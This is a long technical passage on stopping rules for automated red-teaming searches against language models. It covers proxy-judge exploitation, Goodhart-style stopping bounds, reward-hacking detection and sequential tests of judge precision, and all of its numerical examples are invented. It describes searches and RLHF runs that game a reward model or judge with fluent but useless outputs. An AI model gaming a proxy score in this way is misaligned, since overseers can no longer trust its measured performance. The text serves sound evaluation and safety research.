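| Wilson's regret bound | Regret within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, according to the model | A Gaussian process that describes the function and its noise correctly, with a continuous kernel and evaluations that eventually cover the whole space |
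| Wang and colleagues' bound | Regret within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ | The function is a random draw from the same Gaussian process, with bounded slopes and independent normal noise |

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also accounts for the cost of each evaluation. It proves a bound on expected cost-adjusted regret, but only for two infill criteria. Georgiou, Jungen and colleagues (2025) call the choice of when to stop "still an open question" in *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization*.

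Convergence tests have a more basic limit in red-teaming. If a search optimizes a classifier's score, as Lee and colleagues' does, even a perfect guarantee would mean only that no other message was likely to score much higher with that classifier.

### The same test on two constructed histories

A shortened version of Hansen's stagnation test takes the best score from each of the last ten rounds and stops the search if the median of the latest three is no higher than the median of the earliest three. The table shows two invented searches, along with the highest true quality among each round's attacks, which neither search can observe.

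| Round | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A, judge's score | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Search A, true quality | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Search B, judge's score | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Search B, true quality | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

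In search A, the judge overrates one style of response, and each round exploits this further. The median score rises from 0.64 to 0.80, so the test lets the search continue, even though median quality falls from 0.45 to 0.31. In search B, the judge gives partial and complete answers about the same score. The median score starts and ends at 0.71, so the test stops the search, even though median quality has risen from 0.41 to 0.50.

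The same test would give the opposite answer both times if it were applied to true quality. A more sophisticated test on the scores wouldn't help, because no test can determine from scores alone whether the attacks are really improving. As long as exploiting the judge keeps raising the score, a convergence test will prolong the exploitation. If the score is bounded, the test stops the search only after the exploit no longer raises the score.

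The verdict on search B is still useful. The judge no longer favors the better attacks, so the search's improvement comes from luck, and running more queries would be inefficient. The tester should label some of the latest attacks and then repair or replace the judge, but shouldn't conclude that the target has no worse behavior to find.

### Allowing for the proxy's error

The rule that Makarova and colleagues propose does allow for a gap between the score and the real objective. They tune the settings of machine learning models, where the search optimizes accuracy on validation data but the user wants accuracy on new data. In red-teaming terms, suppose the judge's score is never more than $e$ away from true quality, and the search has found an attack whose score is within $r$ of the highest possible. The truly best attack must score at least its quality minus $e$. The attack found scores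 at most $r$ less than that, and its quality can be lower than its score by another $e$. So

$$\text{true regret} \le 2e + r$$

If $e$ is 0.15 and $r$ is 0.05, the true regret is at most 0.35. Searching until $r$ is 0 lowers this limit only to 0.30. Makarova and colleagues therefore suggest stopping once $r$ is about as small as the score's error. In practice, they stop when an upper bound on $r$ falls below the standard error of the validation score. They estimate this standard error from repeated splits of the data.

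This reasoning works only if the judge's errors are small on every attack, because $e$ has to cover the largest one. If one harmless response scores 0.95, $e$ is at least 0.95 and the limit is useless. A tester can't find $e$ by scoring the same response repeatedly either, since the spread of those scores doesn't reveal consistent mistakes. A tester who used that spread as $e$ could stop search A at some point, but only by accident.

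### Running the tests on checked quality

Running the convergence test on gold labels instead of the judge's scores would make it measure the right thing, but with far less data. A tester who checked every fifth round of a Red-TTT search would have only three gold-labeled points in the whole history.

Yes-or-no labels add noise to the test. Suppose the tester labels three random attacks per round and applies the ten-round test to the share of real successes, since a median of yes-or-no labels could only be yes or no. Each end of the window then has nine labels. If the true success rate has risen from 30% to 50%, the later share will fail to exceed the earlier one about 26% of the time, and the test will stop a search that is improving quickly. If the true rate has stayed at 30%, the later share will be higher by chance about 40% of the time, and the search will continue even though it has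 not improved.

Running the test after every round increases the chance of stopping by mistake. Wilson handles this by dividing the allowed risk among all the rounds. Wang and colleagues note that testing only at a few rounds chosen in advance tightens their bound, which suits a tester who can run only a few checks.

A rule that stops the search after too long without a new best value has a different weakness. On a scale from 1 to 5, one generous grade of 5 sets a record that no later attack can beat, so the search will soon end. Noise is also a problem for the termination rule of Georgiou and colleagues, which stops when the next candidate is nearly the same as an earlier one. That rule suits noise-free experiments, where repetition gives no new information, but repeating an attack is informative when the target's responses vary.

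Infill labels would distort the result, as they would in an audit. Labeling either random attacks or the top-scored attack from each round gives a trend with a clear meaning.

A tester could also fit a Gaussian process to the human labels and apply a regret-based stopping rule to that model. The guarantee would then concern attack quality, which is an improvement, but its assumptions would be hard to meet. Yes-or-no labels don't have normal noise, a few dozen labels can't cover the space of possible prompts, and in Wilson's experiments the model went wrong with only six dimensions.

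### Replaying red-teaming runs

None of this establishes which rule would work best for red-teaming, but a tester could find out by replaying logged runs under each rule. The runs would have to continue well past the point where any of the rules might stop. REPRO's logs are unsuitable because each search ended at the first accepted attack. The log should contain every prompt, response and score, with its round number.

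People would then grade attacks from the whole run without seeing the round or the score. The most important attacks to grade are those the search would have returned if stopped at each point, usually the highest-scoring so far. There may be few of these, since a new highest score occurs only about eight times on average among 2,000 independent candidates. An evolving search finds new highest scores more often, but Lapid and colleagues' algorithm, which runs for 100 generations, would produce at most 100 such attacks if the tester looked once per generation. Stopping rules that use checks also need labels for the attacks they would have checked, so the tester should also grade a random sample from each round.

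The tester then applies each rule to the log in order, using only the scores and labels that would have been available at each point. The tester records where the rule stops, what it would have returned, and how many queries and labels it would have used. Because the rules are so sensitive to their settings, the tester should tune them on some behaviors and compare them on others.

Replay works only for rules that don't affect the search until they end it. If a failed check leads the tester to refit the judge, the search then takes a different path that the stored run doesn't contain, so comparing such rules requires new runs.

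Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, carried out much of this program in another field. They reanalyzed runs from seven public studies that had stored both a validation score, which guided the choice of settings, and a test score, which stands in for true quality. Their measure, *overtuning*, is how much worse the current choice's test score is than that of the best earlier choice. They divide it by the largest improvement the run had achieved, so a value of 1 means the search has lost all its gains.

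About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had a value above 1. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs that barely improved on their starting point. Longer searches had more overtuning, though the effect leveled off. The stopping rule of Makarova and colleagues reduced the size of the loss only slightly, in a comparison limited to searches where overtuning was already fairly mild. More data and repeated validation reduced overtuning substantially, which suggests that improving the score can help more than stopping sooner.

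### The best stopping point when quality can fall

POSE assumes that stopping late wastes evaluations but does no other harm. That is reasonable when the search keeps its best solution and the score is the true objective. With a proxy score, the attack the search returns can get worse as the search continues, so the ideal stopping point has to depend on the attack's actual quality.

Let $a_t$ be the attack that the search would return after round $t$, and $Q(a_t)$ its gold-label quality. The best stopping point for quality is the round $t^*$ at which $Q(a_t)$ is highest, or the earliest such round if there is a tie. One way to score a rule that stops at round $t$ is

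$$\text{loss}(t) = Q(a_{t^*}) - Q(a_t) + c\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}}$$

where $c$ is the amount of quality the tester would give up to save the whole budget. Here is an invented 40-round search in which the judge's score rises until the end, with $c$ at 0.1 and POSE calculated from the judge's score with $\alpha$ at 2:

| Stop after round | Quality of returned attack | POSE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.225 |
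| 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | **0.050** |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| 40 | 0.30 | **0** | 0.400 |

POSE treats round 40 as perfect, although the returned attack is half as good as it was at round 20.

Overtuning alone wouldn't be a suitable replacement for the loss above, because it compares the current choice only with earlier ones. A search that stops after its first candidate therefore always has an overtuning of zero. The loss uses the whole stored run, so it also penalizes stopping before the peak.

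The definition also depends on what the tester does with the log. If people will grade the saved attacks and choose the best, stopping late uses extra queries and labels but doesn't worsen the result, and the ideal stopping point is the last round that adds a better attack to the log. If the search automatically returns its top-scored attack, or trains an attack generator and keeps only the final weights, the decline in quality leaves the tester with a worse attack or generator.

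Label noise affects $t^*$ too. The round with the highest average grade will tend to look better than it is (the winner's curse), which makes every rule's loss look too large. The tester can avoid this by choosing $t^*$ with one set of labels and measuring the losses with another.

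## Can a search be stopped before true quality falls?

Once people have graded a whole run, a tester can easily see where the search should have stopped. To stop there during the run, the tester needs evidence of how far the judge's score has diverged from true quality. That evidence could be a limit on how much the two can disagree, a series of outside evaluations, a count of unusual responses, or a calibration done before the search begins.

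### The angle between proxy and true reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule and prove that true quality can't fall before the rule stops the search. They study small simulated worlds with finitely many situations and actions. They describe an agent's behavior as a vector $\eta$ of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is also a vector, $R$, with one number for each pair of situation and action, and the agent's expected total reward is the dot product $\eta \cdot R$.

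A reward is therefore a direction in the space of behaviors. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, measured after removing any part of each that no change in behavior can affect. At 0° the two rewards rank all behaviors identically, and at 90° moving straight along the proxy leaves the true reward unchanged.

The possible behaviors fill a shape with flat walls. An optimizer that starts inside the shape moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if $\theta$ is below 90°. When it reaches a wall, it has to turn and follow it, and the true reward may start to fall. The table gives the gain per unit of movement when the wall turns the path by 60° and $\theta$ is 40°.

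| | Before the wall | Along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| True reward, if the path turns away from it | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| True reward, if the path turns toward it | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The optimizer sees only the first row, so the rule assumes the worst. It stops before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\lVert \eta_{\text{new}} - \eta_{\text{old}} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

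where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's vector. Dividing the left side by that length gives the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy. The cosine is below $\sin\theta$ exactly when this angle and $\theta$ add up to more than 90°, and then at least one possible true reward would fall. In the example, 0.50 is less than $\sin 40° = 0.64$, so the rule stops at the wall.

An optimizer that always takes the steepest path gains less proxy reward per unit of movement after each turn. Once one step fails the test, all later steps fail too, which makes this the best stopping point for the worst case. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, but its Corollary 1 has it right. The printed loop would usually quit before its first step, where the proxy rises fastest.)

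### The cost of the guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, random worlds and decision trees, with proxies that ranged from nearly perfect to unrelated. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on the mix of proxies, so it doesn't predict how often a jailbreak judge will mislead a search. The true reward tended to peak earlier with worse proxies, but the correlation was weak ($r = -0.34$).

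With the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. In random worlds, the median loss was about 0.1%, but in worlds where the agent had to avoid a cliff, a quarter of the runs lost more than 71%.

Stopping early often gave a lower true reward than continuing, even in runs where continuing led to a fall. This is probably because the rule stops where a fall becomes *possible*, which can be well before true reward peaks. According to a line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to the runs with a fall, stopping helped only if the fall exceeded about 21% of the full range of true reward. That figure is rough because the line explains only 23% of the variation.

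The rule requires an upper limit on $\theta$, chosen in advance. If the limit is too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule. If it is too high, the search stops sooner than necessary. A tester who knows nothing about $\theta$ and sets the limit to 90° would stop at the first turn.

### Estimating the angle for attacks

An evolutionary attack search has no table of situations and actions. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating how often each situation-action pair occurs from sampled runs, which could work for a trained attack generator but would be noisy and take a lot of computation. For a population of prompts, the tester could instead sort the target's responses into a few kinds and record the share of each. The population's average score is then the sum of each share times that kind's average score, which is the dot product the proof needs. Edit counts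 and embedding distances don't give the average score in this form, so the guarantee wouldn't hold for them.

This substitution also makes $\theta$ easy to estimate. Because shares always add up to 1, only differences between kinds matter, and $\cos\theta$ is the ordinary correlation between the judge's average scores and the human averages across kinds. A correlation of 0.9 means an angle of 26°, and a correlation of 0.5 means 60°. Here is an invented search:

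| Kind of response | Judge | Human | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.0 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Fluent but nearly useless | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Full answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| *Judge's average* | | | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| *Human average* | | | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The correlation is 0.65, so $\theta$ is 49° and $\sin\theta$ is 0.76. The judge's four scores, after subtracting their mean, form a vector of length 0.64. Multiplying this length by $\sin\theta$ gives a threshold of 0.49. Between rounds 1 and 2, the judge's average rises by 0.18 while the shares move a distance of 0.35. The ratio is 0.52, which is above the threshold, so the search continues. The ratio for the next step is 0.40, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the search at round 2, just before the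 human average falls.

But the rule would also block a much better third round. If 50% of the responses were full answers and only 10% were fluent but nearly useless, the human average would rise to 0.56. The ratio would be 0.29, because the judge gives slightly higher scores to the useless answers.

To estimate $\theta$, the tester would have people label several responses of each kind, then use the largest angle that fits the labels. Every kind counts equally in this correlation, however rare, so the tester can't use a figure from a benchmark full of plain refusals. The estimate can also become outdated, because the search may find a kind of response that isn't on the list or drift toward overrated examples within one kind.

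Karwowski and colleagues also outline a version that, when the rule would stop the search, uses the expensive true reward to improve the proxy, lowers the limit on the angle and continues. They prove that this method reaches the true optimum if the proxy can become as accurate as necessary. Human labels can't guarantee that accuracy, but the method suits red-teaming because a cautious rule then requires more labels instead of leaving attacks undiscovered.

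### Two declines in a row

A tester who can evaluate quality regularly doesn't need to know the angle. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule for platforms that train many language models at once. Some of the training runs use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn a high score from a reward model. After every 15% of training, the platform evaluates each RLHF run on something other than that score, such as a benchmark. If the result drops twice in a row, the platform ends the run and keeps the best saved version.

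If the tester could measure true quality exactly, this rule would correctly handle both invented searches from the discussion of convergence tests. In search A, where the judge overrates one style, quality falls in rounds 13 and 14, so the rule stops the search there and returns to round 12, the best of the ten. In search B, quality never falls twice in a row, so the search continues.

Zhang and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were over-optimized, and recall is the share of over-optimized runs that the rule stopped.

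| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines on an outside evaluation | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 65% of the way through training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The last rule, like a convergence test, uses the run's own measure of progress. It did badly because the loss leveled off at about the same time in good and bad runs.

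Zhang and colleagues simulated all of these training curves, so the table doesn't show how well the rule works on real runs. They programmed 60% of the RLHF runs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then drop by 0.10 to 0.30. The other 40% kept improving to the end, apart from noise. They say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records.

The 1.5% false-positive rate is also misleadingly low, because it counts other kinds of training jobs as healthy runs. Even a rule that stopped every RLHF run would have a false-positive rate of only 64.5%. If all the false alarms came from RLHF runs, about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs were stopped by mistake. With the noisiest evaluations tested, the reported rate rises to 14.0%, which is about 22% of healthy RLHF runs on the same assumption.

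Real searches can also level off, which none of the simulated RLHF runs did. If quality is flat and the evaluation errors are independent, any three consecutive results have a one in six chance of being in descending order. Over ten evaluations, the chance of this happening at least once is 77%. Stopping on a permanent plateau loses little, but an attack search may stay on a plateau for several rounds before it finds a new kind of attack.

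Requiring more declines before stopping makes the rule slower. In the simulation, it stopped 93 jobs when it required two declines, 57 with three, and at most 2 with four. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

This rule is easy to apply to an evolutionary search. After each round or every few rounds, the tester would take a random sample of attacks on the same behaviors and have people or a held-out judge grade them. A held-out judge is practical to use every round, but if it shares the first judge's mistakes, its scores will keep rising too and the rule will never stop the search. Human grades avoid this problem but are fewer and noisier (the next section covers how many a tester needs). If the rule stops the search late, the tester wastes queries but still has the best round in the log. If it stops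 the search too early, the tester loses whatever the later rounds would have found.

### Warning signs without labels

Some researchers look for signs of over-optimization in the responses themselves. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) links over-optimization to responses unlike the proxy's training data, as Gao and colleagues do, so an increase in such responses could be a warning.

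Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model that compresses each response into a short vector and discards information that doesn't help predict human preferences. They compute these vectors for responses from the language model before reinforcement learning, and find their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance of a later response with vector $s$ is

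$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

This *Mahalanobis distance* is large when a response differs from the earlier ones in ways that those rarely differed from each other. If the earlier vectors follow a normal distribution, about 1% of similar responses should exceed a known cutoff. The warning signal is the share of new responses that exceed it.

In training runs with four language models, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply under a standard reward model. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking had much larger distances than the others. Miao and colleagues used the signal to stop training early. On two sets of test questions, GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained without early stopping and above one trained with a penalty for moving far from its original behavior. GPT-4 supplied both the quality ratings and the hacking labels, and for the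 labels it followed the researchers' own criteria, which counted repetition, excessive caution and straying off topic as hacking.

The method needs no gold labels during the search, but it needs a specially trained reward model and a sample of normal responses. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's vectors didn't reliably indicate hacking, and that cosine distance didn't separate hacked responses from normal ones even in the special model. A tester therefore can't expect the same result from ordinary text embeddings. Testers usually can't see the internal vectors of a judge available only through an interface.

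This signal has a more basic problem in red-teaming. A well-defended target usually refuses, so a real success is also an outlier. If the normal sample consists of ordinary responses, the alarm will go off just as the search starts to work. The tester could use confirmed successes as the normal sample instead, but that requires human labels, and the alarm would still go off for new kinds of success. The signal can also miss over-optimization, for example when the judge overrates something common, such as a vague answer, or when the reward model produces nearly the same vector for a real answer and a fabricated one.

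The signal is more useful for choosing which responses to check. An unusual response with a high score could be a new trick that fools the judge or a new flaw in the target, and a tester would want to know about either. An evolutionary search could supply this signal if the tester has an open-weight judge and trains it in the same way, but testers should not use the signal to end a search without labels.

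### Setting the amount of selection in advance

A tester can sometimes work out the right amount of search beforehand. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called HedgeTune for choosing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling. It needs one calibration sample in which every response has both a proxy score and a true score. The method converts each proxy score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. If $r(u)$ is the average true quality at that percentile, the expected quality of the selected response is

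$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\; n\,u^{n-1}\, du$$

HedgeTune finds the $n$ at which this stops rising.

Suppose that real successes make up 2% of responses in the bottom 90% of a judge's ranking, 40% of those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and only 5% of those in the top 1%, which consists mostly of fluent fakes. The chance that the judge's top pick is a real success is highest, at 29%, with $n = 26$ candidates. It falls to 18% with 100 candidates and 5% with 500.

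Khalaf and colleagues tested a proxy score that was correct for all but the top 5% of 60,000 responses, which it ranked in the wrong order. They used a softer form of selection that picks at random but favors high scores to an adjustable degree. With the right setting, it achieved about 10% more true reward than always taking the top score, starting at around 50 candidates. In other tests, some proxies did not match the gold reward model at any point, and the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

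A calibration sample can easily contain too few top-ranked responses, which matter most. Of 200 randomly chosen responses, only about two will come from the top 1%. In the example, there is a 10% chance that at least one of those two is a real success. The tester would then estimate that at least half of the top group is real, and HedgeTune would not limit $n$. Labeling extra responses from the top of the ranking would reduce this risk. The search returns more fakes if $n$ is set too high and may miss rare successes if it is too low.

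The method suits attacks that resample from a fixed source, such as Best-of-N, but not a whole evolutionary search, because each round builds on the last and changes the distribution of responses. A tester could use the method within a single round to decide how strongly to favor high scores when picking parents. But each round would need new labels, and the best setting for choosing one response may not be the best for choosing parents.

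Even for Best-of-N, the best $n$ depends on whether anyone reads the responses that are not selected. Limiting $n$ improves the automatic choice but leaves fewer real successes to find. In the example, 500 candidates contain about 27 real successes, although the top pick is nearly always a fake. A tester who reads the roughly 45 responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles of that sample would find about 18 real successes. The 26 candidates that HedgeTune recommends contain 1.4 on average.

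### When caution hides a flaw

In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, worst-case stopping lost 10% to 44% of the true reward to prevent a fall that happened in fewer than one case in five. They recommend it when avoiding a fall is essential. That is rarely true in red-teaming, because the earlier attacks remain in the log, while stopping too early can leave a dangerous flaw undiscovered.

When serious failures are rare, average quality is also the wrong measure for deciding when to stop. Suppose every attack in round 10 gets a partial answer that human raters score 0.4. By round 20, 95% of the attacks score 0.1, but the other 5% get a complete and dangerous answer that scores 1.0. The average has fallen from 0.40 to 0.145, so a rule based on it would probably have stopped the search. But a person who labeled 100 attacks from each round would find about five serious failures in round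 20 and none in round 10.

A tester looking for rare failures should therefore apply the two-decline rule to the share of attacks that people confirm as serious, not to the average rating. This share will be noisy because most samples will contain few or no such attacks, so one bad check shouldn't end the search. It is still a good reason to label more attacks and look for a flaw in the judge. If the judge needs repair, the tester can then resume from the best confirmed round with the new score.

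A strict stopping rule makes more sense when nobody will review the results. Without review, a late fall in true quality can ruin a trained attack generator, and further search adds false successes to the reported attack success rate (ASR). The generator can easily be restored if earlier versions were saved, but only gold labels can correct the ASR.

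## How many checks does a stopping decision need?

A tester who checks a search as it runs wants to act as soon as the labels are convincing. This requires a test that allows for repeated looks at the data, which an ordinary significance test doesn't. With such a test, telling a good judge from a poor one can take about 15 gold labels, and noticing that a good judge has started to fail takes about as many.

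### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary 5% test assumes that the tester fixes the number of labels in advance and looks at the result once. A tester who looks after every batch and acts on the first significant result is more likely to act on a false alarm, meaning a result that is significant only by chance. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) explains that repeated looks add false alarms that would have faded by the planned end to those that would still be there. With ten evenly spaced looks at normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With no limit on the number of looks, it rises to 100%, as Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference*.

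In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated surveys where the true effect was zero and tested for an effect after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary 5% test found a false effect in about 35% of 1,000 simulations, while a test designed for continuous monitoring did so in fewer than 5%.

If the tester plans only a few looks, the simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at each one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Pocock's method, which applies the same stricter limit at every look. For ten looks, the significance level at each is about 1.1% instead of 5%. The tester must fix the number of looks beforehand.

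### Wald's test for judge precision

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), allows a look after every label. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a judge's precision is 80%, which would be good enough, or 50%, which wouldn't. Each label adds the logarithm of how much likelier it is under 50% than under 80%:

$$\text{confirmed attack: } \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} = -0.470 \qquad\qquad \text{refuted attack: } \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = +0.916$$

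If both error rates are set at 5%, the limits are $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05) = \pm 2.944$. The tester rejects the judge if the total reaches the upper limit, accepts it if the total reaches the lower limit, and otherwise labels another attack. Four refuted attacks in a row are enough to reject the judge, and seven confirmed attacks in a row are enough to accept it.

A label moves the total by −0.193 on average at 80% precision and by +0.223 at 50%. Allowing for the 5% of wrong verdicts, the total moves an average of about 2.65 in the right direction before the test stops. Dividing 2.65 by the average movement per label gives about 14 labels for the good judge (80%) and 12 for the poor one (50%). The actual averages are about 16 and 14, because the last label usually pushes the total past the limit rather than exactly to it. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs 28 labels.

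A very poor judge fails sooner. At a precision of 22%, the pooled figure in Schwinn and colleagues' audit, five or six labels are usually enough. The hardest case is a precision of about 66%, where the total tends neither to rise nor to fall. The test then needs more than 20 labels on average, and the judge is almost equally likely to pass or fail.

The calculation treats each label as independent evidence, so the tester should remove near-copies and then pick accepted attacks at random.

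### Estimating precision while watching it

A tester can use Wald's test to choose between two values, or a *confidence sequence* to estimate the value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. For an ordinary 95% interval, that probability holds only at one sample size, chosen in advance.

One way to build the sequence is to test every possible precision $p_0$ at once. After $n$ labels, of which $k$ are confirmed, the tester computes

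$$E_n(p_0) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{p_0^k(1-p_0)^{n-k}}$$

The numerator is the probability of the labels, averaged over all values of precision, and the denominator is the labels' probability if precision is $p_0$. If $p_0$ is the true value, this ratio has an expected value of 1 at every point. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The 95% confidence sequence therefore keeps every $p_0$ whose ratio is still below 20.

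Suppose 21 of 60 randomly chosen accepted attacks are real successes. The ordinary 95% interval for precision is about 24% to 48%, while the confidence sequence gives 18% to 55%. The confidence sequence is wider because it has to remain valid whenever the team stops. Molitor and colleagues show a similar tradeoff in a reanalysis of a survey with 18,021 respondents, where ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects and confidence sequences did so for 20.

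The tester can stop labeling once the interval is narrow enough, or once it lies entirely above or below a precision that matters. Arviv and colleagues list both stopping rules for model evaluation. The formula weights the possible precisions (equally, in this case), and those weights have to stay fixed once labeling begins.

### When a sound judge starts to fail

These methods assume that precision stays constant, but in a search it may start at 80% and fall once the attacks begin to exploit the judge. A tester who passed the judge after 16 labels and stopped checking would miss this. Continuing to add to Wald's total would detect the drop slowly. After 40 labels at 80% precision, the total averages about −7.7, and if precision then fell to 50%, it would take about 48 more labels to reach the upper limit.

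Detecting a change at an unknown time is a separate problem in statistics. The standard tool is the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It uses the same steps as Wald's test but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + s_n)$$

The value of $s_n$ here is −0.470 for a confirmed attack and +0.916 for a refuted one. Early good results can't offset later failures. The tester raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a chosen limit, here 4.

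Suppose 8 of the first 10 labels are confirmed, and Page's total is zero after the tenth. Here are the next nine:

| Label | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | refuted | refuted | confirmed | refuted | refuted | confirmed | refuted | confirmed | refuted |
| Page's total | 0.92 | 1.83 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 3.20 | 2.73 | 3.64 | 3.17 | **4.09** |
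| Wald's total | −1.01 | −0.09 | −0.56 | 0.35 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 2.16 |

Page's test raises an alarm at label 19, when Wald's has not yet reached a decision threshold. Page's test can also be used to estimate when the trouble began. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the running sum without resets reaches its minimum at roughly the point of change. Here the minimum is at label 10, the last time Page's total was zero, so attacks from label 11 onward are suspect.

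The test will eventually raise a false alarm, so statisticians describe it by two averages instead of one error rate: the time between false alarms and the delay before it detects a real change. With a limit of 4, the test raises a false alarm about once every 417 labels if the judge stays at 80%, and it detects a judge at 50% after about 16 labels. Lowering the limit to 2.944 cuts the delay to about 12 labels but increases false alarms to about one every 160 labels. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that, when false alarms are very rare, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a substantially shorter worst-case average delay.

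An alarm doesn't show whether the search found a weakness in the judge or a provider updated the judge or the target during the run. The tester can check for a changed judge by rescoring some stored responses and comparing the scores. Whatever the cause, the earlier estimate of precision no longer describes the current attacks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) says of monitoring in general that old calibration guarantees may need rebuilding after an alarm.

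Precision can also fall without any new exploitation. If the search drops each behavior after its first accepted attack, only the hard behaviors remain, so the tester should compare labels from the same set of behaviors.

### How a reserve judge becomes part of the proxy

A held-out judge can supply more verdicts than a person can, but it loses its value if its verdicts are used to choose attacks. Suppose the held-out judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed attacks, and a tester shows it 50 failures, looking for one that both judges accept. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The tester is then selecting attacks that both judges wrongly accept, so the held-out judge has become part of the proxy score.

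*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists "checking a stopping condition" among the ways that people overuse held-out data. It demonstrates the danger with 20,000 data points that had random labels and 10,000 random attributes each, split into a training half and a holdout half. A program kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined the best 500. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both halves, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on such data.

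Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, limits what the analyst can learn. It compares a statistic's value on the training data with its value on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the same experiment.

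*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler rule for machine learning competition leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With scores from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.05, an entrant can see only about 20 improvements, however many times they submit.

An ordinary leaderboard reveals much more about the hidden labels. An entrant can submit random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With the 4,000 hidden labels that Blum and Hardt used, about 400 random submissions would be enough to produce a leaderboard accuracy of roughly 57%, though the true accuracy is still 50%. The error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many can make it ten times as large. Under the Ladder, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions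 raises the error bound by only about a quarter.

The guarantee weakens if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the required number of hidden labels grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten searches that share a reserve set and exchange information would raise the same problem.

These methods transfer only partly to red-teaming. A competition can score any submission against one fixed set of labels, but every new attack produces a new response that needs its own label. Fresh labels on randomly chosen responses avoid the problem of reusing a sample, but neither they nor noise added to a reserve judge's average score will remove that judge's consistent mistakes.

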